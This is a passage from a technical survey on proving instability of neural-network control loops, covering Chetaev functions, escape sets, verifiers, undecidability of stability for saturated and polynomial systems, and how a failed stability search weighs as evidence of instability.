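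The result applies only near the goal. The overshooting controller that ended in a cycle between 0.1 and −0.1 has slope −1.1 at the goal, so the goal is unstable, but every trajectory ends up within 0.104 of it. Linearisation therefore disproves local stability here without showing that any trajectory diverges.

If the largest eigenvalue modulus is exactly 1, the linear part doesn't determine whether the fixed point is stable. For example, the maps x − x³ and x + x³ both have slope 1 at 0, but only the first is stable there.

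A computed eigenvalue of 1.0000001 isn't convincing either, since rounding could account for the excess. Checking two determinants often avoids the problem. If det(I − A) < 0, then A has a real eigenvalue above 1, and if |det A| > 1, some eigenvalue has modulus above 1. When the entries of A are rational, a computer can evaluate both determinants exactly.

### A goal on the boundary between ReLU pieces

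A ReLU neuron may switch on or off exactly at the goal, and in a network without biases every neuron in the first layer does. The loop then has a separate matrix for each adjoining piece instead of a single Jacobian matrix at the goal, and the eigenvalue test can give the wrong answer for both stable and unstable loops.

The loop that sends a positive x to −2x and a negative x to −x/4 is exponentially stable, even though one of its slopes, −2, has modulus greater than 1. A large negative eigenvalue does not prove instability here because the state leaves the region where that slope applies after one step, and the other slope applies to the next.

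An eigenvector v with a real eigenvalue λ > 1 proves instability if it points into the piece where its matrix applies. For every small α > 0, the state αv moves to λαv, farther out on the same ray, and it keeps moving outwards as long as the linear formula holds. Simpson (2016), in *The stability of fixed points on switching manifolds of piecewise-smooth continuous maps*, studies loops with a single boundary through the goal. Each piece is a half-space, so either v or −v always points into the piece where the matrix applies. Several neurons can cut the space into narrower wedges, so the engineer has to check that v or −v lies in the correct wedge.

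The opposite failure is less obvious. Consider the loop

x_{k+1} = y_k − 0.4 ReLU(x_k) + 1.4 ReLU(−x_k)
y_{k+1} = −0.9 ReLU(x_k) + 0.5 ReLU(−x_k).

Each piece alone would be stable, because both eigenvalues have modulus 0.95 for positive x and 0.71 for negative x. But from (1, 0.35) the state moves to (−0.05, −0.9), then to (−0.83, 0.025), and then to about (1.19, 0.41), which is roughly the starting state enlarged by 19%. Scaling the starting state scales the whole path by the same factor, so the same growth occurs arbitrarily close to the goal.

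To prove instability, we multiply the pieces' matrices in the order the trajectory visits the pieces. The product for these three steps has an eigenvalue of 1.186, and a trajectory that starts along its eigenvector, close to (1, 0.35), visits the pieces in the assumed order. An engineer can search for such products by trying all short sequences of pieces, although the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

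Random rollouts may miss this kind of instability. In one of Simpson's examples, numerical results indicate that almost every starting state converges, at an average rate of about 6% per step. But a state that starts exactly on one of three particular rays cycles through them and diverges, growing by about 9% every three steps. A random draw will practically never land on one of these rays.

If the plant is also piecewise linear near the goal, the expanding ray proves that the loop is unstable. For a curved plant, the piecewise-linear loop is only an approximation. Simpson proves that if the approximation is asymptotically stable, the true loop is too, but only conjectures that the same holds for instability.

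### Chetaev functions

The Soviet mathematician Nikolai Chetaev found a criterion for instability that doesn't depend on a linear approximation. Bof and colleagues give a version for discrete time. Take a closed ball around the goal 0, and let V be a continuous function such that

- V(0) = 0;
- there are states arbitrarily close to 0 with V(x) > 0;
- V(g(x)) > V(x) at every state x in the ball with V(x) > 0.

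Then 0 is unstable. Suppose a trajectory starts in the ball at a state x₀ with V(x₀) = a > 0. While it remains in the ball, V keeps rising, so the trajectory stays among the states in the ball where V ≥ a. These states form a closed and bounded set, on which the rise per step has a smallest value above zero. If the trajectory never left the ball, V would grow without limit, which is impossible because a continuous function is bounded on the ball. So the trajectory leaves the ball, however close to 0 it started.

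The second condition is easy to forget, and *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* states a version of the theorem without it. Without that condition, V = −x² would prove every equilibrium unstable, because V is never positive and the third condition would therefore hold automatically.

Lyapunov's own first instability theorem requires a function that is positive and rising in a whole neighbourhood of the goal. Chetaev's condition applies only where V is positive, which matters when some directions expand and others contract. The loop that multiplies x₁ by 1.5 and x₂ by 0.1 is an example. The function

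V(x) = 0.8x₁² − 1.01x₂²

is positive only in two wedges around the x₁-axis, and it rises by about x₁² + x₂² at every step.

This function comes from AᵀPA − P = −Q, the equation that yields Lyapunov functions for stable linear loops. If the loop is unstable and Q is the identity, the solution P has a negative eigenvalue, and V = −xᵀPx is a Chetaev function. The calculation that fails to produce a Lyapunov function therefore proves instability. The equation may have no unique solution when two eigenvalues of A multiply to 1, but Bof and colleagues show that shrinking A slightly before solving the equation avoids this.

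A Chetaev function can also prove instability where linearisation is inconclusive. For x_{k+1} = x_k + x_k³, V = x² works because it rises at every step. In the rotating system whose trajectories all converge to an unstable goal, V = θ works because the angle increases wherever it is small and positive. An engineer can therefore detect that instability without running long simulations from starts ever closer to the goal. The proof rules out only stability, so it is consistent with every trajectory converging.

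In continuous time, *Chetaev Instability Framework for Kinetostatic Compliance-Based Protein Unfolding* (2022) requires the function only to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slopes are bounded near each state. The function therefore doesn't have to be smooth, and a ReLU network qualifies.

For differential equations, the theorem also has a converse, which guarantees that an unstable equilibrium has a Chetaev function. The protein study credits the converse to Efimov and collaborators, but *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* traces the first converse theorems to Krasovskii and more general ones to Krasovskii and Vrkoč, who worked independently. An engineer could therefore search for both functions at once, since a Lyapunov function exists if the goal is asymptotically stable and a Chetaev function exists if it is unstable. Both searches would fail for the frictionless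 pendulum, which is neither asymptotically stable nor unstable.

### Escape sets

An escape set is a set of states, some positive distance from the goal, that no trajectory leaves. Every trajectory that enters it fails. In the saturated loop, the set of all x ≥ 2.1 is an escape set. There the next state is 1.5x − 1, so the state changes by

0.5x − 1 ≥ 0.05.

The state stays above 2.1 and grows by at least 0.05 at each step, so it eventually exceeds every bound. The growth inequality covers infinitely many starting states and steps.

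Trajectories that cannot leave the escape set do not converge to 0, and the steady growth of the state there proves that they also diverge. The saturated loop is still locally stable, since it is exponentially stable at 0. However, a region that contains any state from the escape set cannot be one from which all trajectories converge.

The growth of 0.05 also leaves a margin for model error. If the plant's next state differs from the model's by at most 0.04, the state still grows by at least 0.01 per step, so the proof holds for the plant too. The single state 2 also meets the definition by itself because it is an equilibrium, but it has no margin, since a push of a billionth towards the goal starts a trajectory that converges.

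When a second equilibrium attracts trajectories, an ordinary Lyapunov search can find an escape set around it. In the PolarNet example, trajectories that started above 0.558 settled at 0.903. The function (x − 0.903)² decreases along all of them, so any of its sublevel sets that lies above 0.558 is an escape set for the intended goal.

### Checking an escape set with a neural-network verifier

In more than one dimension, an engineer can describe a proposed escape set by a function h, perhaps fitted to the late states of suspicious rollouts. The set consists of the states in a box B where h(x) ≥ 0, and the goal must lie outside it, with h negative there. If leaving B already counts as a failure, the verifier has to prove that every x in B satisfies at least one of these conditions:

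h(x) < 0, or g(x) lies outside B, or h(g(x)) ≥ 0.

This has the same form as the condition that Li and colleagues check for Lyapunov functions. They use their verifier, α,β-CROWN, to prove stability and safety, but the inequalities don't depend on whether the set is desirable. For a continuous-time loop, they prove that trajectories can't leave a safe set {h ≥ 0} by checking

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x)

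for some α > 0 wherever h(x) ≥ 0. Applied to a set away from the goal, the same check proves that trajectories can't get back.

The verifier replaces each nonlinear operation by straight lines that lie above and below it. If a neuron's input z ranges from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

for any α between 0 and 1. Working backwards through the network, the verifier combines these lines into one linear bound on the whole expression, whose minimum over a box is easy to calculate. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the smaller boxes.

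In the saturated loop, the next state is 0.5x + ReLU(x − 1) for x ≥ −1. On the box [0, 3], the upper line gives 1.17 at x = 1, but the true next state is 0.5. Splitting the box at 1 makes the bound exact. On [2.1, 3] the neuron is always on, so the verifier finds the growth of 0.05 without splitting.

α,β-CROWN usually runs a gradient search for a state that violates the condition before it computes any bounds. The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Here "falsified" means the proposed escape set is wrong, for example because it includes the state 1.9, which moves to 1.85. The controller may still be unstable. "Unknown" usually means the tool ran out of time.

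Bounds computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic contain rounding errors. A strict proof needs either arithmetic that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or a margin that clearly exceeds the accumulated error.

### Proving a second equilibrium or a cycle

If a region contains a second equilibrium, not every state in that region converges to the first. With one state variable and a continuous g, a change in the sign of g(x) − x proves that an equilibrium exists. In the saturated loop, g is continuous and g(x) − x is −0.05 at 1.9 and 0.05 at 2.1, so there is an equilibrium somewhere in between.

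With several state variables, the usual tool is the interval Newton method. Let F(x) = g(x) − x, let X be a box with midpoint m, and let J be a matrix of intervals that contains the Jacobian of F at every state in X. If every matrix in J is invertible, compute a box N that contains

m − M⁻¹F(m) for every matrix M in J.

If N lies inside X, then X contains exactly one equilibrium, which also lies in N. If N and X don't overlap, X contains none. The computer rounds every interval outwards, so the conclusion holds despite rounding errors.

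For a small example, replace the clipped controller by a tanh network with one neuron, which gives x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k − tanh(x_k). Then F(x) = 0.5x − tanh(x). On X = [1.9, 2.0], the slope of F lies between 0.414 and 0.430, and F(1.95) is about 0.0147. The method gives

N ≈ 1.95 − 0.0147/[0.414, 0.430] ≈ [1.914, 1.916],

which lies inside X. This proves that the loop has a second equilibrium near 1.915, even though the goal at 0, where the slope of the loop is 0.5, is exponentially stable.

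For larger networks, α,β-CROWN can bound the Jacobian over a box. For a ReLU network on a linear plant, the calculation is more direct because the equilibrium equation is linear on each piece of the network's domain. The engineer solves the equation on each piece and checks that the solution lies in that piece.

A cycle of p steps has p unknown states that satisfy g(x₁) = x₂, g(x₂) = x₃ and so on, until g(x_p) = x₁. The interval Newton method applies to this larger system, and the resulting boxes must exclude the goal. For the overshooting controller, the calculation can be done by hand. Two steps starting near 0.1 map x to 0.25x + 0.075, whose only fixed point is 0.1. This formula assumes that the controller is at its limit on both steps, which is true at 0.1 and −0.1.

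The factor 0.25 also shows that the cycle attracts nearby states, so every start in a small interval around it fails to converge to the goal. If the factor's magnitude were above 1, the cycle would repel nearby states, and perhaps only states that are on the cycle or land exactly on it would fail. Either kind of cycle refutes the claim that every start in the region converges, but an attracting cycle is the more serious defect. A single cycle at a fixed distance from the goal doesn't refute local stability.

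In continuous time, we can look for a trajectory that crosses a chosen surface and returns to the same point. Interval Newton then applies to the map from one crossing to the next, provided that the program can enclose the motion in between. Some cycles need no computer. For the system

ẋ₁ = x₂ + (1 − x₁² − x₂²)x₁, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + (1 − x₁² − x₂²)x₂,

an example in Kellett's survey, the squared radius s = x₁² + x₂² satisfies ṡ = 2s(1 − s). Trajectories on the unit circle therefore stay there, and s is a Chetaev function for the origin, because it rises wherever 0 < s < 1.

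### Validated simulation

Validated simulation can prove that a suspicious rollout fails. At each step, it computes a box guaranteed to contain the true state. If one of these boxes lies entirely inside an escape set, the trajectory fails and the simulation can stop.

Suppose the saturated loop starts in [2.05, 2.06]. The next two boxes are [2.075, 2.09] and [2.1125, 2.135]. The second lies above 2.1, inside the escape set, so every start in the original interval diverges. The finite horizon is no longer a problem, because the simulation covers the first two steps and the escape set covers all later steps.

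A start at 2.001 takes 12 steps to reach the escape set. Errors grow by a factor of about 130 over those steps, which is harmless when they begin near 10⁻¹⁶. For the start at 2 − 10⁻¹⁶, a double-precision enclosure would run from the largest representable number below 2 to 2 itself. It would contain the equilibrium at 2, which doesn't converge to the goal, as well as states that do, so the result would be inconclusive, whereas the ordinary simulation gave a wrong one.

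Li and colleagues compute such boxes for neural loops. Their verifier bounds the next state over the current box, uses the result as the new box and repeats. The boxes may grow even when the set of true states doesn't. If a loop rotates the state by 45° at each step, the smallest upright square that contains the rotated square has sides √2 times as long, so after 20 steps the box is 1,024 times too wide. Smaller starting boxes help, and so does bounding several steps as one expression, since linear bounds preserve dependencies between variables. In a chaotic loop, the boxes still grow exponentially, so the method can decide only trajectories that reach an escape set early.

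In continuous time, each box must also allow for the error of the integration step. For the slow spiral above, Euler's method with a step of 0.01 makes an error of about 0.005% of the distance at each step, which is larger than the false outward drift of 0.004%. A validated version would therefore not certify that the distance grows.

A successful validated simulation disproves the claim that every trajectory starting in the region around its start converges. It can't disprove local stability, because that would require failing trajectories that start arbitrarily close to the goal.

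### Learned certificates of instability

Most researchers who train networks as certificates want to prove that a control loop behaves well. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) surveys Lyapunov functions, barrier functions, which prove that trajectories stay in a safe set, and contraction methods, which prove that trajectories approach one another. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a more general scheme in which a proof rule turns a requirement into conditions on a function, and a program then constructs a function that meets them. *Hyperlyve* (2026) aims to certify asymptotic stability throughout a given region and assumes that the goal is the only equilibrium there.

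A short search found no work from 2024 to 2026 that trains a network as a Chetaev function, or as any other certificate of instability for a neural loop. The closest related work tries to create instability on purpose. *On necessary conditions of instability and design of destabilizing controls* uses control Chetaev functions to design controls that destabilise a system, for example to produce oscillations. Braun and Kellett are interested in destabilising a point because a controller may need to keep a machine away from obstacles.

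The usual method of training on samples and then verifying should carry over to Chetaev functions, with some changes. The training loss penalizes only samples where V > 0, so a network that is negative everywhere except at the goal would have zero loss. The designer could prevent this by requiring V to be positive along a fixed ray, such as an expanding direction from a rollout.

Verification is harder near the goal. Tools for Lyapunov functions often exclude a small ball around it, but a proof of instability has to hold inside that ball. A function verified only outside the ball can still prove that some state near it moves far away, which may be all an engineer needs to know. If the loop is piecewise linear near the goal, using a ReLU network without biases as V avoids the problem. Both V and g then scale with distance, so checking the surface of one small box also covers every smaller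 box.

*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard even when the network has a single neuron, so no method for proving instability is likely to be fast on every loop.

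## What no algorithm can decide about stability

No algorithm can decide for every neural controller whether the closed loop is stable, even when the plant is linear and the network has a single hidden layer. An engineer could run two programs side by side, one looking for a proof of stability and the other for a proof of instability, but whichever two programs are used, neither will finish for some controllers.

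### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A yes-or-no question about a family of systems is decidable if some program takes the description of any system in the family, always stops, and gives the right answer. Otherwise it is undecidable. The description must be finite, so the results below assume rational weights and coefficients. Undecidability always concerns a whole family, because for any single loop, either a program that just prints "stable" or one that just prints "not stable" is right.

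A question is semi-decidable if some program stops exactly when the answer is yes. When the answer is no, the program runs forever, and the user can never tell whether the answer is no or the program just needs more time. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, use the older term "recursively enumerable" and recall the standard fact that a question is decidable exactly when both it and its opposite are semi-decidable. If both are, we can alternate between the two programs one step at a time, and one of them must stop.

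### The theorem for saturated loops

Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, study loops of the form

x_{k+1} = sat(Ax_k),

where A is a square matrix of rational numbers and sat cuts off every component at −1 and 1. They prove that no algorithm can take A and decide whether 0 is globally asymptotically stable, as Eduardo Sontag had conjectured. The journal version appeared in 2001.

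These loops can't diverge, because after one step the state is in the box [−1, 1]ⁿ and stays there. Local stability is easy to decide, because the loop is linear close to 0, so 0 is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1. But no algorithm can decide, for all such loops, whether every starting state reaches 0.

For example, let A = [[4, −2], [8, −4]]. Since A² = 0, the linear loop x_{k+1} = Ax_k reaches 0 from every start in two steps. In the saturated loop, however, (1, 1) is a fixed point, because A takes it to (2, 4) and sat cuts that back to (1, 1). A start in the box reaches 0 exactly when |2x₁ − x₂| < 1/3, which is true for only a sixth of the box. The fixed point makes this failure easy to detect, but other failing loops have no such simple sign.

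Korda extends the theorem to neural controllers. The function sat applies the clip function from the first section, which takes two ReLU neurons, to each component. Take the plant x_{k+1} = u_k and a network with 2n hidden neurons that outputs sat(Ax). The closed loop is then exactly the saturated loop, so no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for linear plants with ReLU controllers. The result doesn't depend on this unusual plant, which merely copies its input. For the plant x_{k+1} = Fx_k + u_k, the controller can output sat(Ax) − Fx, which gives the same closed loop. This takes 2n more neurons, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

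### How a loop can run a program

The proof turns a computer program into a matrix. Blondel and colleagues start from a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They store the tape on either side of the reading position in the digits of two numbers. With two symbols, 0 and 1, they use the base-4 digits 0 and 2, so the symbols 1, 0, 1 become

2/4 + 0/16 + 2/64 = 0.53125.

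To move the tape by one place, the loop multiplies by 4 and removes the leading digit. For example, 4 × 0.53125 − 2 = 0.125, which encodes 0, 1. Each step of the machine is therefore affine on each of finitely many boxes in the plane. The digits 1 and 3 never occur, so the boxes have gaps between them, and combinations of sat can join the affine pieces continuously across the gaps.

Stability concerns every starting state, including those that encode meaningless configurations. The proof therefore needs an undecidable question about all of a machine's starting configurations. Hooper found one in 1966, when he proved that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts from every configuration, whatever is on its tape.

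Blondel and colleagues then add a variable z that acts as a switch. It stays at 1 only while the other variables encode a machine that is still running. Otherwise it falls at least as fast as under the map

h(z) = sat(2 sat(z) − sat(2z)),

which takes 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0. Once z is 0, the loop sets the other variables to 0 as well. Negative values of z behave the same way with the signs reversed. So a trajectory can avoid 0 forever only if the machine has a configuration from which it never halts, and every such configuration provides one. Finally, they spread the nested uses of sat over successive time steps, which gives a single large matrix A.

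The failing trajectories in this construction are extremely fragile. If a single disturbance lowers z from 1 by a billionth, the gap between z and 1 at least doubles at every update, and z reaches 0 within 30 updates.

The size of A depends on the machine, and Blondel and colleagues leave open whether the question is still undecidable for saturated loops with some fixed number of state variables. For continuous piecewise-affine loops in general, three state variables are enough to make the question undecidable. It is decidable with one, and they leave the case of two open.

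### Confirming stability

If a saturated loop is globally asymptotically stable, a program can always prove it. Blondel and colleagues credit the idea to Sontag. Let B be the closed box [−1, 1]ⁿ and write f(x) = sat(Ax).

1. Check that every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1. If one doesn't, the loop isn't asymptotically stable.
2. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, compute f^k(B), the set of states that trajectories from B can reach in exactly k steps. Stop when this set lies strictly inside B, without touching its boundary.

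The program can compute these sets exactly, because each is a finite union of polytopes with rational corners. The number of polytopes may grow by a factor of up to 3ⁿ at each step, since sat has three linear pieces per component.

Suppose the program stops at step k. Since f maps B into itself, each set f^j(B) contains the next one, so from step k on every component of the state lies strictly between −1 and 1. Because sat outputs such a value only when it leaves its input unchanged, the loop follows x_{j+1} = Ax_j from then on and converges to 0.

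Conversely, suppose the loop is globally asymptotically stable. A trajectory that comes close enough to 0 then stays strictly inside B, and every trajectory comes that close at some step. The covering argument we used with Massera's lemma shows that a single number of steps is enough for all starts in B, so the program stops.

The matrix A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] from the earlier sections has no negative entries, so the corner (1, 1) always produces the largest values and (−1, −1) the smallest. From (1, 1) the state moves to (1, 0.5), (1, 0.25), (1, 0.125) and then (0.75, 0.0625), and the program stops at k = 4.

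A successful run also gives a finite formula on B for the sum of squared distances, the Lyapunov function from the section on converse theorems:

V(x) = ‖x_0‖² + … + ‖x_{k−1}‖² + x_kᵀPx_k,

where P solves AᵀPA − P = −I. A search that tries these functions for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on therefore certifies every saturated loop that is globally asymptotically stable.

Even so, a search that fails for every k up to 1,000 does not prove that the loop is unstable. If we could compute from A a value of k by which the search must succeed on a stable loop, we could run the search that far and declare the loop unstable if it failed. We would then have an algorithm that decides whether a saturated loop is stable, and no such algorithm exists. Blondel and colleagues show that, for infinitely many n, there is a saturated loop with n state variables that takes every starting state exactly to 0 in a bounded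 number of steps, but needs more than 2ⁿ steps for some of them. The same holds with any computable function of n in place of 2ⁿ. A linear loop with n state variables that takes every starting state to 0 in finitely many steps never needs more than n steps.

### Why no method confirms every failure

Global asymptotic stability of saturated loops is thus semi-decidable but not decidable, so no program halts on exactly the saturated loops that are not globally asymptotically stable.

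This limits the methods for proving failure in the previous section and any invented later. Suppose a computer can check a certain kind of certificate, and a valid certificate always proves failure. A program could go through all finite texts in order of length and stop at the first valid certificate. If every failing loop had a valid certificate, this program would make failure semi-decidable, which it is not. So for any such kind of certificate, some failing loops have none.

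For each period, a program can check whether a saturated loop has a nonzero cycle by solving finitely many systems of linear equations. If every loop that fails to be globally asymptotically stable had such a cycle, failure would be semi-decidable. Blondel and colleagues conclude that some failing loops have no cycle and no fixed point other than 0.

We can't prove every failure with escape sets made of finitely many boxes with rational corners either, but we can prove every failure that has a margin. Suppose a loop has a closed escape set K whose image f(K) lies inside K without touching its boundary. Then we can cover f(K) with small rational boxes that lie within K. The union C of these boxes is also an escape set, because f(C) lies in f(K) and therefore in C. A search over finer and finer grids will find such a set. Any loop for which no search succeeds must therefore be a failing loop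 without such a margin.

### Planners and polynomial systems

Three preprints from 2026 extend undecidability to other kinds of systems. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, treats model predictive control. Let the plant be x_{k+1} = 2Ax_k + u_k, and let the controller plan only one step ahead. It minimises ‖u‖² + ‖z‖², where z is the next state and has to lie in the box [−1, 1]ⁿ. Since u = z − 2Ax, this cost equals

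2‖z − Ax‖² + 2‖Ax‖².

The best z is therefore the point of the box closest to Ax, which is sat(Ax). The planner reproduces the saturated loop exactly, so the difficulty also arises without a neural network. Löfberg uses another construction to show that three state variables and six inputs are enough. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the constructions and says he verified the results himself. The calculation above is short enough for a reader to check.

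The question is older for differential equations. In 1976 V. I. Arnold asked whether an algorithm can decide the stability of an equilibrium when the equations are polynomials of a fixed degree. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, answers that no algorithm can for a certain fixed number of variables and a certain fixed odd degree. Stability here has the ε–δ meaning of the first section and doesn't require convergence. Korda states that he obtained the results with ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and takes no intellectual credit for them. The main theorem of the two-part argument has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. His further claims, including that five variables are enough, had not been checked this way when he wrote.

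Shevchenko and colleagues prove the corresponding result for global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial systems of every odd degree from three upwards, given enough variables. Stability is again semi-decidable, because every stable system of this kind has a rational Lyapunov function of the form that Ahmadi and El Khadir found, and Alfred Tarski's algorithm can determine whether one of a given size exists. A program can therefore confirm that a stable system is stable by trying one size after another. Shevchenko and colleagues also formalised their main theorem in Lean. As a corollary, they show that local asymptotic stability is undecidable for general polynomial systems of degree three or more, whereas for saturated loops the eigenvalues of A determine it.

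### Questions that are decidable but hard

A decidable question may still take too long to answer. Ahmadi and Parrilo point out that Tarski's method can decide, for any given degree, whether a polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function of that degree. But they prove that even searching for a quadratic one is strongly NP-hard in general. "Strongly" means the problem remains hard even when all the numbers in it are small.

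They prove the same for several other questions, including whether a cubic system is locally or globally asymptotically stable, whether its trajectories stay bounded, and whether every trajectory that starts in a given ball converges to the goal. They also caution that such results guarantee hard cases only when the number of variables is large, and often don't give an explicit example.

A particular controller may therefore be easy to settle. Blondel and colleagues show that global asymptotic stability is decidable for saturated loops with a symmetric matrix A. If λ is the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues, then

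‖sat(Ax)‖ ≤ ‖Ax‖ ≤ λ‖x‖,

so ‖x‖² is a Lyapunov function whenever λ < 1, and if λ ≥ 1 the loop isn't asymptotically stable. The matrices in the undecidability proof encode programs, which a trained controller has no obvious reason to do. Löfberg likewise notes that his theorem doesn't prevent engineers from verifying particular controllers. A general method, however, must sometimes return no verdict or run forever.

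### Allowing a tolerance

In the construction by Blondel and colleagues, the system's stability can depend on whether z is 1 or 1 − 10⁻⁹, a difference few real sensors could detect. *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2018) therefore studies a relaxed problem called δ-stability. For a chosen δ > 0, the program must answer either "stable" or "unstable under some numerical perturbation of size at most δ". If both are true, it may give either answer.

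The overlap between the answers helps. Suppose a program can compute a number x to any accuracy but never exactly. If x is 0, the program can never confirm this. But it can always report correctly either that |x| < δ or that x ≠ 0, because both answers are correct when x is close to 0 but not equal to it. The program computes x with an error of at most δ/3, then reports that |x| < δ if the result is at most δ/2 in magnitude, and that x ≠ 0 otherwise.

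Gao and colleagues prove that δ-stability is decidable if we limit the states to a bounded region and the time to a horizon T. For most nonlinear systems of practical interest, deciding the ε–δ version then requires only polynomial memory, although it may take exponential time. Without the time limit, the problem is undecidable again. A program could find a horizon at which the system fails, but it could not confirm that the system is stable by checking any finite horizon.

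The time limit also changes what stability means. The unstable system ẋ = x meets the bounded ε–δ condition for every T, because a trajectory that starts within εe^(−T) of 0 stays within ε until time T. It is more useful to fix both distances in advance and ask, for example, whether every trajectory that starts within 0.1 of the goal stays within 1 of it until time T and is within 0.01 of it at time T.

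For a discrete-time loop, we can use a tolerance without a time limit. Suppose that g maps a box D into itself and increases the distance between any two states by a factor of at most L, with distance measured as the largest difference in any component. Suppose also that the engineer has already certified that every trajectory entering a small set S around the goal converges. We divide D into cells of width h, small enough that any cell containing the goal lies inside S. We draw an arrow from one cell to another, or to itself, if g maps the centre of the first to within h(L + 1)/2 of the centre of the second. Every step of every trajectory in D then follows an arrow. Next, we delete the cells that lie entirely inside S.

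- If the remaining arrows contain no circuit, no trajectory can stay outside S for more steps than there are cells, so every start in D converges to the goal.
- If they contain a circuit, the centres of its cells form a cycle that the loop can follow with a disturbance of at most h(L + 1)/2 per step. This disturbed trajectory never converges.

With h = 2η/(L + 1), the disturbance is at most η. The program always stops, and whichever answer it gives is correct.

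The drawback is the number of cells. If D has sides of length 2, L = 2 and η = 0.01, each axis needs 300 cells. That makes 90,000 cells with two state variables and about 7 × 10¹⁴ with six. Dividing η by ten multiplies the number of cells by 100 with two state variables and by a million with six.

The tolerance also makes a negative answer weaker. In the saturated scalar loop of the first section, every trajectory that starts in [−1.99, 1.99] converges to 0. At 1.99 the state moves inwards by only 0.005, so a disturbance of 0.01 per step can hold it there. With η = 0.01 the program uses about 500 cells and finds a circuit. With η = 0.001 it uses about 5,000 cells and proves that every trajectory from the region converges.

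An engineer could keep reducing η until the program confirms convergence. If every start in D converges, the program eventually confirms it, because an asymptotically stable loop with a continuous map always tolerates some disturbance. If some start does not converge, the program reports failure at every η, but none of these reports proves that the undisturbed loop fails. The engineer therefore has to stop at some η, and a natural choice is the size of the errors in the real sensors and actuators.

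## How much a failed search counts as evidence of instability

An engineer often has to decide whether to use a controller before any program has proved it stable or unstable. A failed search is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. To apply the rule, we have to define "stable" as exactly what a certificate would prove, for example that the goal is asymptotically stable and every trajectory that starts in a region D converges to it. "Unstable" then means only that this claim is false.

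### The odds calculation

As an illustration, suppose that 200 of 1,000 controllers from the same training process are unstable. A sound search never certifies an unstable loop, so it fails on all 200. Let c be the share of stable loops that it certifies. If c = 0.3, the search certifies 240 of the 800 stable loops and fails on the other 560. A controller on which the search failed is then unstable with probability 200/760, or about 26%, which is not much more than the 20% before the search. If c = 0.95, the search fails on only 40 stable loops, and the probability is 200/240, or about 83%.

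In general, failure has probability 1 for an unstable loop and 1 − c for a stable one, so

odds of instability after failure = odds before × 1/(1 − c).

| c | Factor | From a 1% prior | From a 20% prior | From a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4% | 26% | 59% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.3% | 45% | 77% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 17% | 83% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50% | 96% | 99% |

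Let c be the probability that the search certifies a controller that is stable. A complete search has c = 1, so its failure proves that the controller is unstable. If a search never certifies anything, c = 0 and its failure is no evidence of instability. The prior also matters. If only 1% of the controllers are unstable, a controller is still probably stable after a search with c = 0.95 fails.

Counting c directly requires knowing which of the uncertified loops are stable. It is much easier to count r, the share of all loops that the search certifies. Since every unstable loop is among the failures, a prior probability p of instability becomes

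p/(1 − r)

after a failure. A search that certifies 10% of the loops it tries can therefore raise the probability of instability only by a factor of 1.11. Also, r = c(1 − p), so c is at least as large as r.

The search fails for every kind of instability, so a failure doesn't indicate which kind a controller has. Suppose 50 of the 200 unstable controllers diverge when started at some point in D, while the other 150 end in a small cycle or at a second equilibrium. After a failure with c = 0.95, the probability of instability is 83%, but the probability of divergence is 50/240, or about 21%.

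With c = 0.95, the search fails for 200 unstable and 40 stable loops, so a loop for which it fails has an 83% probability of being unstable. A falsifier that finds a failing trajectory for 90% of the unstable loops, and never reports one for a stable loop, would find one for 180 of the 200. If it finds nothing, the loop is one of the remaining 20 unstable and 40 stable loops, and the probability of instability drops to about 33%.

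Multiplying the factors from two tests is normally valid only if the tests' errors are independent. Independence is guaranteed here because the search fails on every unstable loop and the falsifier finds nothing on any stable loop. The errors might not be independent if the falsifier also flagged stable loops that miss a deadline, since slow loops may also be harder to certify.

### Certified and true regions of attraction

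To measure c, we need loops already known to be stable. For questions about individual starting states, one loop is enough. Suppose a certificate covers a share v of the loop's true region of attraction, and we draw a starting state at random from a larger box. Then v replaces c, and learning that the state lies outside the certified set multiplies the odds that its trajectory fails by 1/(1 − v).

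Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of certificate on the same systems. One was a tanh network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, which they trained on Zubov's equation and verified with dReal. The other was a polynomial of degree six from a sum-of-squares program. The equations were fixed and involved no neural controller, so the differences come from the methods alone. The percentages are presumably shares of the true region of attraction within the domain they studied, and the factors follow from them:

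| System | Network | Sum of squares | Factor, network | Factor, sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 95.64% | 94.17% | 23 | 17 |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 85.12% | 70.88% | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Two-machine power system | 82.52% | 18.53% | 5.7 | 1.2 |

The two methods performed about equally well on the easiest system. On the power system, the fact that a starting state lies outside the sum-of-squares region is very little evidence of instability. The sum-of-squares method works with polynomials, so it has to replace the sines in that system's equations with a Taylor expansion, and Liu and colleagues report that raising the degree didn't seem to help.

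A quadratic Lyapunov function can certify a larger region than a neural one, as it did in an example with ten state variables. The neural network in that example had only one layer because a larger one would have been hard to verify.

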